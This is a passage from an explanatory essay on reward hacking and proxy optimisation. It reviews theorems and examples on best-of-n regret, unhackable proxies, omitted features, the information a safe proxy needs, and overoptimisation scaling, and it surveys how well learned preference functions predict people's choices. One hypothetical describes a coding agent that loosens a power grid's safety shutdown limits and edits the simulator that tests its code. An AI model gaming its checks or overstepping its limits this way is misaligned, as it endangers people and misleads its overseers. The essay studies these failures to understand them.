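With a typical error of 0.01, the limit on regret is 0.01 if the good output makes up one in 16 of the base model's outputs, and 0.25 if it makes up one in 10,000. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 in the rarer case would require a typical error below 0.004. A proxy can therefore be accurate enough to find common good answers but not exceptional ones.

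This worst-case result shows that a small average error isn't enough for a guarantee. It doesn't show that real proxies with small average errors usually choose badly. The same work proves that best-of-n can get close to the limit if the base model covers good outputs very evenly and the developer chooses *n* well. Past a critical *n*, the guarantee no longer holds and performance can get worse.

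The outcome the proxy rates highest is a particular problem because nobody knows in advance which one it will be. Under the bounds in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a policy that takes the highest estimate needs data covering every policy it might choose, while one that marks down uncertain estimates needs data covering only the policy it has to match.

### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a much stricter condition than low regret. They call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers true utility. Two policies may tie on either measure.

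Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it scores one set of clean rooms above another, the owner values that set at least as much. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts all three rooms equally can be hackable or unhackable when their true values differ. It is unhackable if the kitchen is worth 2 and the other rooms are worth 1 and 1.5. It is hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

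When policies can choose at random, almost every proxy is hackable. The two utility functions that ranked Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in the same order are unhackable if the traveller can choose only a city. If she can also choose the coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam, they become hackable, because they disagree about whether the coin flip is better than Bangkok.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as true utility does or be constant, in which case it is useless. For policies that can mix freely, the argument is short:

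1. Take the best policy and the worst policy, on which the two functions agree, and any third policy.
2. Find the mixture of best and worst that the proxy values exactly as much as the third policy. Do the same for true utility.
3. If the two mixtures differ, take one halfway between them. One function prefers it to the third policy and the other function doesn't, so the proxy is hackable.
4. An unhackable proxy must therefore give the same mixture as true utility for every policy, which means that the two functions differ only in their zero point and unit.

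The theorem still holds when we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy. To avoid this result, a function fitted to a finite ranking would have to get every gap between outcomes exactly right, but a ranking gives only their order.

The condition is weaker for a finite list without gambles. There is always an unhackable proxy that differs from true utility, such as one that treats two neighbouring outcomes as equal. But an unhackable proxy still can't reverse the order of any pair. The flat-hunter's 2,000 listings form about 2 million pairs, and a proxy with 99.8% accuracy would reverse about 4,000 of them.

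Whether a proxy is hackable is therefore a poor guide to how well it will choose. The normal proxy with a correlation of 0.8 reverses a fifth of all pairs, yet the option it chooses is at the 99.5th percentile on average. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts excellent policies that score low on the proxy, even though an optimiser would be unlikely to find those policies.

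*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that fits the comparison with chance better. The proxy only has to correlate with true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlated with shorter commutes as long as cars drove normally, but a policy trained to maximise average speed made commutes longer than under the base policy.

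## Why can searching harder with the same proxy do worse than chance?

A proxy can beat a random draw when a program searches a little and lose to it when the program searches a lot. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with only three outcomes. A language model can answer a question in three ways, and true utility is the probability that the answer is acceptable:

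| Answer | Share of ordinary answers | True utility | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives 60% of its weight to true utility and 40% to a spurious feature. People rewarded this feature in the training comparisons, although it doesn't make an answer acceptable. The third answer scores 1.0 on it, while the other two score 0.2 and 0.3.

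Chance here means taking one ordinary answer from the model, which has an average true utility of 0.743. The proxy looks very good on ordinary answers, where its correlation with true utility is 0.88 and it correctly orders 92% of pairs of different answers, but it gives its highest value to the worst answer.

Now let a program choose by best-of-n. It takes the third answer whenever that is among the draws, and otherwise the first answer if it can. The average true utility of its choice is

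$$0.4 + 0.5\times 0.98^n - 0.3\times 0.49^n.$$

| Draws | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.844 |
| 18 | 0.748 |
| 19 | 0.741 |
| 50 | 0.582 |
| 100 | 0.466 |
| no limit | 0.400 |

The first few draws help because they usually include the first answer, which the proxy correctly prefers to the second. The third answer rarely appears in four draws but appears 64% of the time in 50. In general, an outcome that makes up a share *p* of the base distribution starts to matter after about 1/*p* draws. If the third answer were one in a million, the proxy's choice would beat an ordinary answer until *n* reached about 360,000.

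Gans works out the same example for training with a KL penalty. When the penalty is weak enough, the trained model gives the third answer almost every time. With β = 0.02 the average true utility is 0.85, higher than best-of-n ever achieves, but with β = 0.005 it is 0.55. The average falls below the baseline when β is less than about 0.008.

A program that ranked the three answers at random and searched until it had seen all of them would choose each a third of the time, for an average of 0.633. That is worse than the average for an ordinary answer, because ordinary answers are seldom the bad one, and an equally thorough search with this proxy does even worse.

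### Features that the proxy leaves out

Gans assumes that the worst answer has the highest proxy value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proposed a model to explain why bad outcomes get high proxy values. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, restates the model and examines what it proves.

An outcome is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. Increasing any feature uses more of a fixed supply of resources. The proxy rises with every feature it includes, but it omits at least one that true utility depends on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a search that reaches the highest possible proxy value sets every omitted feature to its lowest value. If an omitted feature were any higher, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy value. Using those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes would then raise the proxy value, so the search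 could not have reached the highest one.

For example, a builder who used the flat-hunter's proxy to design a flat on a fixed budget would leave out the windows, because they could always spend the money on floor space instead.

Neth's example has two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. Neither can be negative, true utility is *x* + *y*, and an outcome is affordable if

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

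The best feasible outcome has both features at 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. A proxy that counts only *x* is highest at *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, where the true utility is 4.25. Maximising this proxy loses 1.75 in true utility for someone who starts at (3, 3), where it is 6, but gains 0.25 for someone who starts at (2, 2), where it is 4.

The regret is 2.40 in both cases. Neth uses this number to decide when a proxy is worth having. If the work of finding and maximising true utility would use up less than 2.40 units of utility, doing that work would be better than relying on the proxy.

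Whether the proxy's choice does worse than chance depends on how the random outcome is drawn. The proxy's choice beats the average for a uniform draw from all outcomes within the budget, which is a true utility of only about 3.8 because most such outcomes leave part of the budget unspent. But if the whole budget of 20 is divided at random between the two features, the average is about 6.1, and no outcome that spends the whole budget is worse than the proxy's choice.

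### When is it bad to lose the omitted features?

The (2, 2) case shows that minimising an omitted feature can still leave a person better off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of outcomes within the budget that reach that level is closed and bounded when the limits on how low each feature can go are ignored. In practice, this mainly means that if someone keeps giving up one feature to gain others, true utility eventually falls below that level.

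They prove that compactness holds if and only if maximising any such proxy can push true utility down to any level, provided some omitted feature can go low enough. In Neth's example, *x* can never exceed 4.32, however little is spent on *y*. If *y* could fall to −10, maximising *x* would reduce true utility to −5.7.

Neth argues that compactness is too weak because the omitted feature may not be able to go low enough to do harm. The example satisfies compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) still gains. Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that has a worst possible value. If we squeeze *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any outcomes, compactness no longer holds, but optimizing the proxy still takes someone from (3, 3) to a worse outcome.

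Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** Every affordable outcome with the highest true utility has some omitted feature above its lowest value. The proxy's maximiser then can't be the best outcome, so there is some regret.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted feature is above its lowest value now, and every affordable outcome that has it at its lowest value is worse than the present situation. Maximising the proxy then leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

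The starting point (3, 3) meets Actual Balance, but (2, 2) doesn't. Both conditions use only the order of outcomes, so they make sense even when there is no meaningful measure of how much more a person prefers one outcome to another.

Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem shows that the search will minimise the feature, and the condition is that every outcome with the feature minimised is worse than the present one. The condition is still useful because people can use it to work out what to ask. The flat-hunter should ask whether any affordable flat without windows would be better than where she lives now, but to do that she has to think of windows first.

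The theorem about omitted features also assumes that every feature always competes for the same budget. If windows saved more on lighting than they cost, a builder who maximised floor space would put them in. The search must also be free to make small trades. The 2,000 listings are a fixed set, so the largest flat among them may happen to have excellent windows. The theorem describes where the search ends, but Neth points out that it doesn't show how soon the damage begins or whether true utility rises first.

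### Acting without information and optimising without information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, base their theory on the gap between two chance baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or true utility. The second is an uninformed reward function, which also contains no such information, but the agent maximises it with full knowledge of its environment.

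They illustrate the gap with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network scoring camera images does everything it can to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world may look nothing like ours.

They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call average true utility below it catastrophic. By this definition, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it does better than a random function.

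The theory assumes that the gap exists, and its size depends on what the agent controls. One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy counts outages and passed tests, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator that tests its code. The paper's baseline for this example is the grid as people run it today, on the grounds that an agent acting at random would get almost no changes accepted. That is plausible if people review the changes. Random commands sent directly to the grid would probably do much more damage.

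### How many bits does a safe proxy need?

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about true utility that a proxy must contain if its maximiser is to reach the safety threshold. It depends on how attainable outcomes are. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might be in. If no outcome has an attainability above *a*, then

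$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{a}\left[t\log_2\frac{t}{v} + (1-t)\log_2\frac{1-t}{1-v}\right],$$

where *t* is the safety threshold and *v* is the average true utility from maximising the best uninformed function, plus half its standard deviation.

A special case, which doesn't need the half standard deviation, shows where the formula comes from. Every outcome is either safe, with a true utility of 1, or unsafe, with a true utility of 0. Each is safe with probability *v*, independently of the rest. The agent will be in one of *L* equally likely situations, and each outcome is available in only one of them.

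1. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which situation will arise. In each situation, the agent takes the available outcome with the highest proxy value. The proxy therefore has *L* different maximisers, and each might be the one that counts.
2. Without information about true utility, each maximiser would be safe with probability *v*. Raising this probability to *t* takes at least as many bits as the expression in square brackets.
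3. Outcomes in different situations are independent, so information about one maximiser is no help with the others. The designer needs that many bits *L* times over. Making some maximisers safer than others doesn't reduce the total.

Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants the agent's choice to be safe half the time. This takes 2.33 bits of information per situation, or 2.3 million bits for a million situations. Since a comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, a person would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons. If only one outcome in a million is safe, the total rises to 9 million bits. The number of situations therefore matters much more than the rarity of safe outcomes. A ranking of 20 examples carries at most 61 bits, enough for 26 situations when 1% of outcomes are safe.

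Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive in practice. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion probably overstates what the theorem shows. Fully describing an outcome may take terabytes, but the formula uses the number of bits needed to find some safe outcome. In the simple case they use to interpret the formula, that number is about 20 if one outcome in a million is safe. It would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were astronomically rare, and they don't estimate how rare they are.

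Bits can also come from sources other than human comparisons. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing, and any information about people's preferences in that writing counts towards the total. A requirement of a few billion bits might therefore be achievable, although meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee that the proxy is safe.

### What if preferences generalise?

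The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent. If they were, learning that the flat-hunter loves one flat would reveal nothing about an almost identical flat next door. Anyone who fits a utility function to examples relies on similar outcomes having related utilities.

This assumption greatly affects the number of bits, as it did for the ranking of the 2,000 listings. If true utility is linear in ten known features, the roughly 65 questions that determine its weights are enough for every situation, whether there are ten or a billion. The theorem's minimum, which grows with the number of situations, doesn't apply to someone whose utility has this form.

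Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem allows an extreme form of generalisation. They divide outcomes into known groups, where true utility is the same throughout a group and independent between groups. One example therefore reveals everything about its group and nothing about any other. The formula stays the same, except that it uses the attainability of a whole group, meaning the chance that the agent can reach any outcome in it.

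They argue that this barely reduces the number of bits. If the results of actions are certain, and the outcomes in a group are always available or unavailable together, then a group is exactly as hard to reach as a single outcome. But this is the least favourable assumption for generalisation. If a group instead contains a million outcomes, each available in one environment in a million, independently of the others, then the agent can reach the group in 63% of environments, and the factor 1/*a* falls from a million to 1.6. Real outcomes are between these cases, because similar outcomes tend to be available together but aren't always.

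People's preferences probably follow broad patterns with many exceptions rather than dividing into independent groups, and neither theorem covers this case. The theorems do explain why a proxy for a capable agent needs more information than a proxy for a weak one. An agent that can reach the highest-rated outcome in any situation will find whichever outcome the proxy rates wrongly, so the designer has to get every rating right in advance.

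### Why a little optimisation helps

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise too hard. The agent starts with an even mix of the best uninformed policies and maximises the proxy minus a KL penalty for moving away from that mix. For any limit above zero bits, some proxy within that limit and some strength of optimisation give higher average true utility than every uninformed policy. This requires only that the policies in the mix sometimes differ in true utility.

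The proof uses a proxy made by adding random noise to a small multiple of true utility. As the agent begins to optimise, average true utility changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between the proxy and true utility across the mix. Because the noise is unrelated to true utility, the small multiple makes this covariance positive, so the first bit of optimisation helps.

The same calculation explains the rise and fall in Gans's example. The covariance between the proxy and true utility over ordinary answers is 0.0097, so a very strong penalty, β = 1, raises the average from 0.743 to about 0.753. The third answer has little effect on this covariance because it makes up only 2% of ordinary answers. An unlimited search, however, picks the answer with the highest proxy value, however rare it is.

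The proof shows that a helpful proxy exists, but not that people would get one by ranking examples. Errors in a learned proxy can be systematic, and if its covariance with true utility is negative, even the first step of optimisation does harm. The proof also doesn't establish how much optimisation is right, and the gain could be tiny.

### The point where true utility turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true utility can rise and then fall. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. All possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a policy with no randomness.

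The proxy and true utility each correspond to a direction in this solid. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90°, a step in the proxy's direction also raises true utility. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. On that face, the direction that raises the proxy fastest may lower true utility.

The smallest case has one state and three actions. Suppose a support worker has a ten-hour day. An hour answering tickets is worth 2, an hour fixing the faults that cause them is worth 3, and an idle hour is worth nothing. Her manager's proxy is the number of hours she spends answering tickets.

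| Stage | Tickets | Faults | Idle | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 h | 7 h | 3 h | 21 |
| No idle time left | 6 h | 4 h | 0 h | 24 |
| Highest proxy value | 10 h | 0 h | 0 h | 20 |

The steepest route to a higher proxy value takes time equally from fixing faults and from idle time. At first, half of each extra hour on tickets comes from idle time, so true utility rises. Once the idle time is gone, every extra hour comes from fixing faults, and true utility falls. The directions of steepest increase for the proxy and for true utility are 79° apart at the start and exactly opposite once no idle time is left.

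The final result is worse than the starting point, but it still beats dividing the day at random, which is worth 16.7 on average.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such a drop occurs in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and a walk along a cliff edge. They drew a true reward function at random and made ten proxies by mixing it with a second random function in different proportions. They trained agents on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. True reward rose to a peak and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. The drops were less severe when agents gave less weight to later rewards.

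The 19.3% figure shows that the effect doesn't require a specially designed example. It isn't an estimate of how often learned proxies fail in practice, because it depends on how many poor proxies the researchers included and counts drops of any size. It also doesn't show how often the agents did worse than chance, because it counts only falls from the peak. The same runs would allow that comparison, since the agents act at random at zero optimisation pressure.

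### Stopping before the turn

Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry to derive an early-stopping method, prove that it avoids the drop, and bound its regret. They also derive a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward function is uncertain.

A manager could use a stopping rule if she knows that the direction of true utility is within an angle θ of the proxy's direction. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is then at most φ + θ from the direction of true utility, so it can't lower true utility if φ + θ is 90° or less. She stops before the first step that exceeds this limit.

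In the support worker's case, θ is 79°. The first stretch goes straight in the proxy's direction, so φ is 0° and the manager continues. In the next stretch, φ is 30°, so θ + φ is 109° and she stops at the peak of 24.

The manager gives up some true utility to keep the guarantee when the proxy is better than she feared. Suppose tickets were worth 3 an hour and faults 2. The true angle would be 41°, and true utility would keep rising to 30. If she knew only that the angle was at most 79°, she would still stop at six hours of tickets, with a true utility of 26 and a regret of 4. If she assumed too small an angle, she would lose the guarantee. Nobody can calculate the angle without knowing true utility, so her upper limit on it has to come from other evidence about how wrong the proxy might be.

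Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy during the search so that it always includes the features that currently add the most and the least true utility per unit of resources used. They prove that this leads to the best outcome if the other features stay fixed and a compactness condition holds. Neth objects that this method requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and that people use proxies because they can't do that.

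Neth prefers to maximise the proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This simpler strategy requires no angle or list of features, but someone has to notice the decline. Neth warns that the harm may appear late and that true utility may fall for unrelated reasons. Even without these problems, detecting a decline can require checking many answers. In Gans's example, the share of acceptable answers falls from 84% with 4 draws to 81% with 10. A developer would have to check nearly 1,800 chosen answers at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

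## How well do learned utility functions predict people's preferences?

The harm from searching with a proxy depends partly on the proxy's initial accuracy. In studies of organ allocation, functions fitted to one person's choices have correctly predicted roughly 75% to 85% of that person's further choices. This is well above the 50% expected from guessing, though easy questions can inflate such scores. It is also close to the highest possible score, because people often change their answers to the same question.

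### Ranking a handful of options out of fifty

Decision analysts also test their fitting methods on simulated people, but less often than one might expect. Wójcik (2024), in *Experimental analysis of the properties of models and decision support methods*, complains that most publications on new methods present an application but don't compare the method with its competitors. Kadziński, Wójcik and Ciomek (2022) ran such a comparison in *Review and experimental comparison of ranking and choice procedures*. Grillo and Zappalà (2026) ran another in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* and report how the results change with the number of ranked examples.

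In the simulation, each set contains 10 to 50 options with random scores on three to nine criteria, and a higher score is always better. A simulated person ranks three, four or five options from the set. She places up to five blank cards between neighbours in her ranking, with more cards for a larger gap in utility. The cards give the program some information about distances that a plain ranking lacks. The program then fits a utility function that, much as in UTA, is a sum of increasing functions, one per criterion. It uses this function to rank the whole set. In later sessions, she ranks a few more options and the program updates the function. A quarter of the simulated people make no mistakes, and the rest put between 8% and 22% of pairs in the wrong order, depending on the error setting.

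The best method got these results, averaged over all the settings:

| Sessions | Examples ranked, with repeats | Finds the true best option | Pairs in the right order | Options in exactly the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 3–5 | 40% | 79% | 15% |
| 3 | 9–15 | about 47% | about 84% | 19% |
| 10 | 30–50 | about 60% | about 90% | 29% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the averages and gains that Grillo and Zappalà report, and could be off by a few points. Chance here means ordering the options at random.

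Missing the best option probably isn't disastrous in this setting. If the proxy and true utility were jointly normal, an accuracy of 79% would imply a correlation of 0.79, and the option the proxy ranked highest out of 20 would have an expected true utility at about the 93rd percentile.

But a random order is a weak baseline when everyone knows that higher scores are better. An analyst could add up the criteria with equal weights, without asking the person anything. By a rough calculation from the simulation's formulas, this would put about three quarters of the pairs in the right order. An older version of the card method, which treats the cards as constraints in a linear program, got 75% after one session, so those few ranked examples seem to have added almost nothing to its pairwise accuracy. Heitzig and Dima used random polynomials, so an analyst couldn't assume that higher scores were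 better. This is probably a large part of why their proxy did so much worse with 20 examples.

The blank cards helped only a little, possibly because most neighbours in these rankings are close enough in utility to get one card or none. Averaged over all sessions, the best method found the best option 50% of the time with the cards and 47% without them.

Wójcik found that the most robust recommendations come from methods that consider many functions compatible with the ranking. In Grillo and Zappalà's simulation, the methods that did this found the best option less often than the single best-fitting function did (44% against 50%). These results may not conflict, because Grillo and Zappalà averaged the scores of 200 separate functions instead of combining the functions into one recommendation. Wójcik's experiments also show a trade-off between robustness and flexibility, with models that can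 reproduce more kinds of ranking giving less robust recommendations.

### Hit rates and hard questions

Market researchers have a similar test for conjoint analysis, in which respondents rank or choose between descriptions of products. They hold back some of the questions, fit utilities to the rest, and calculate the hit rate, which is the share of held-back questions where the respondent chose the product with the highest fitted utility. Guessing gives a hit rate of 50% with two products per question and 25% with four, so 60% is modest with two products and strong with four.

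The difficulty of the questions also matters, as *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates. The researchers asked 289 people online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each person compared all 28 pairs of the resulting eight profiles. The researchers then fitted one Bradley–Terry score per profile to everyone's combined answers.

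If the fitted probabilities are right, always predicting the higher-scoring patient would match about 85% of individual answers. It would match about 90% on the 19 of 28 pairs where one patient is better on at least one attribute and worse on none, but only about 73% on the nine pairs that involve a trade-off. Someone who knew only that youth, health and light drinking count in a patient's favour would do equally well on the 19 pairs without a trade-off, with no fitted function. These percentages are calculated from the published scores, not from a test on new answers.

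Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, asked harder questions. Their patients had eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. Most questions used random values for all eight, so hardly any pair had an obvious answer. The 404 people in their analysis answered 60 questions in each of three to five sessions, over up to two weeks. The researchers fitted a small neural network to each person's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. When they trained it on the first session, its error rate started at about 14% for the steadiest people and 24% for the least steady. Guessing would get 50% wrong. The heart-transplant functions also had an error rate of 24%.

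### Asking the same question twice

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently people answer by repeating questions about which patient should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed the order of the patients and features to make repeats harder to recognise. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial questions. Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger group, where people gave their usual answer 80% to 94% of the time, depending on the question.

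Few of these changes came from misclicks. In the larger study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. People changed their answers most often when the function fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores.

This wavering limits how accurate any proxy can appear. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to each question 86% of the time. A proxy that always predicts her usual answer will match only 86% of the answers she actually gives. If the proxy is right about her usual answer on 90% of questions, and its errors are unrelated to her wavering, it will match

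$$0.9\times 0.86 + 0.1\times 0.14 \approx 79\%.$$

If a person gives her usual answer to a question 86% of the time, a proxy that correctly predicts about 90% of her usual answers can have a measured accuracy of only 79%. The proxy still matches her answers more often than they match each other, since two of her answers to the same question agree 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

The assumption of unrelated errors probably fails, because the person's changes of answer and the proxy's errors both tend to occur on close calls. An error on a close call barely lowers measured accuracy, since her answers there are nearly random anyway. It also loses her little true utility if she wavers because the two options are about equally good to her. But she might waver because an important question is hard for her, and then the error could lose her a lot.

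Close calls are also a problem for fitting. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the hardest questions are the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, but her answers to them are also the least stable.

The published stability figures are somewhat too high, because they count whichever answer a person gave most often as her usual one. Someone who answered a question six times by flipping a coin would look 66% stable on average.

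Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate function to each session and compared their predictions on all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two functions for the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. Functions can disagree even when the person's preferences haven't changed. When the researchers ran the same test on simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule without error, the functions agreed on only 89% of pairs. If real preferences are about as hard to learn as that rule, more than half of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session.

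Functions for two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, which is surprisingly close to the 80% for two functions for the same person. However, the comparison makes people look less consistent than they are, because the researchers fitted each same-person function to a single session. They fitted the functions for different people to all of each person's sessions, which makes those functions more reliable.

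### Would she stand by her answers?

Even a proxy that predicts all of a person's first answers may fail to capture what they would want after thinking it through. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, a 2025 interview study on kidney allocation, describes participants who changed their minds while explaining their answers. Two reversed their view on whether a patient's dependants matter after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another began to treat weekly working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Others wanted more information than the comparison gave them and said it might change their judgement.

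Repeating the questions doesn't show which answers to trust. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the people with the steadiest answers relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or working out what they cared about, which would make the later ones better. These explanations lead to different utility functions, and the choices alone don't show which is correct.

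People who answer steadily don't necessarily endorse their answers, either. The participants with the steadiest answers tended to rate more features as important than their choices reflected. This evidence is weak, because the difference between groups was only borderline significant and disappeared when participants ranked the features instead of rating them.

### One function for many people

A developer who fits one function to many people's comparisons must combine conflicting preferences. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, a 2020 follow-up to the study by Freedman and colleagues, notes that that study's scores pool all respondents' answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such pooled scores represent.

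They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the fitted function, such as the identity of the person answering. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit orders the outcomes by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an outcome wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate value for every outcome.

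For example, a housing association asks 100 tenants to compare a lawn, a playground and vegetable beds as designs for a shared garden. The 60 tenants without children rank the lawn first, the playground second and the beds third. The 40 with children rank the playground first, the beds second and the lawn third. The association doesn't record who has children.

| Design | Wins against lawn | Wins against playground | Wins against beds | Borda count |
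|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Playground | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Beds | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted function gives its highest value to the playground, although 60 of the 100 tenants prefer the lawn to every other design. If the association had left out the beds, which nobody ranked first, the lawn would have received the highest value. Which outcome the function values most therefore depends on which other outcomes people compared it with.

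Tenants can also exploit the rule. If the 60 childless tenants falsely claimed to prefer the beds to the playground, the playground's count would fall to 40% and the lawn would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the people who supply comparisons for training AI systems have the same incentive to misreport.

Each person compared every pair, so the fitted kidney scores had to fall in the same order as the shares of comparisons won, from 94.0% for the young, healthy light drinker down to 6.4% for the old heavy drinker with cancer. This match is therefore not evidence that the scores predict anyone's choices well.

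Hidden context can also come from a single person. If someone weighs the patients differently when she is tired, and the function has no input for tiredness, it combines her rested and tired preferences by Borda count.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

The Borda winner may or may not be the design with the highest average utility. The answer depends on how much the tenants care, which their rankings don't show:

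| | Childless: lawn | Childless: playground | Parents: lawn | Parents: playground | Average: lawn | Average: playground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents care more | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Childless tenants care more | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Both cases are compatible with the same rankings, so the fitted function picks the playground in both. The playground is the best choice in the first case, but in the second it gives the tenants less than half the average utility they could have had.

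Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the learned choice. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take for any group of people. A distortion of 1 means no loss. The second case has a ratio of 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7.

In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utilities multiplied by β, gives the probability of each choice. Setting β = 1 gives the usual formula, and a larger β makes people's answers more consistent. With β = 5, someone chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 99.3% of the time.

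Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person answers only one question, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. In the worst case, then, a group loses about 8% of the achievable average utility with β = 1 and about 60% with β = 5. More consistent people make the worst case worse because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how much people care.

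Standard Bradley–Terry fitting has a distortion at most of the order of β². When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, which is roughly twice the minimum possible. A voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves the minimum by choosing at random from a mixture of options that no other mixture beats in pairwise votes.

The difference becomes much larger when a developer also limits how far the trained model may move from the original one. The distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two answers in each comparison aren't drawn independently. A training method based on maximal lotteries still has a distortion of only about β/2.

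These are worst cases, and they don't show how much a typical group loses. They also assume that different people's utilities can be added up.

The size of the gaps between scores matters less in some applications. Freedman and colleagues used their scores only to break ties between allocations with the same number of transplants. In their simulated kidney exchange, the highest-scoring patients received a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results hardly changed.

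## What happens when reward models trained on human comparisons are optimised?

Developers of language models rely on fitted scores much more heavily than the kidney exchange did, both for best-of-n sampling and for training. To measure how this affects true utility, people would have to judge a huge number of answers at every stage of the search.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using another reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), scored 100,000 pairs of answers and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised answers to score highly on each proxy, and recorded the answers' gold scores as a substitute for true utility.

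### The gold score rises and then falls

As optimisation got stronger, the proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 draws and 10 for 60,000. These formulas fitted the gold scores for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning:

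$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

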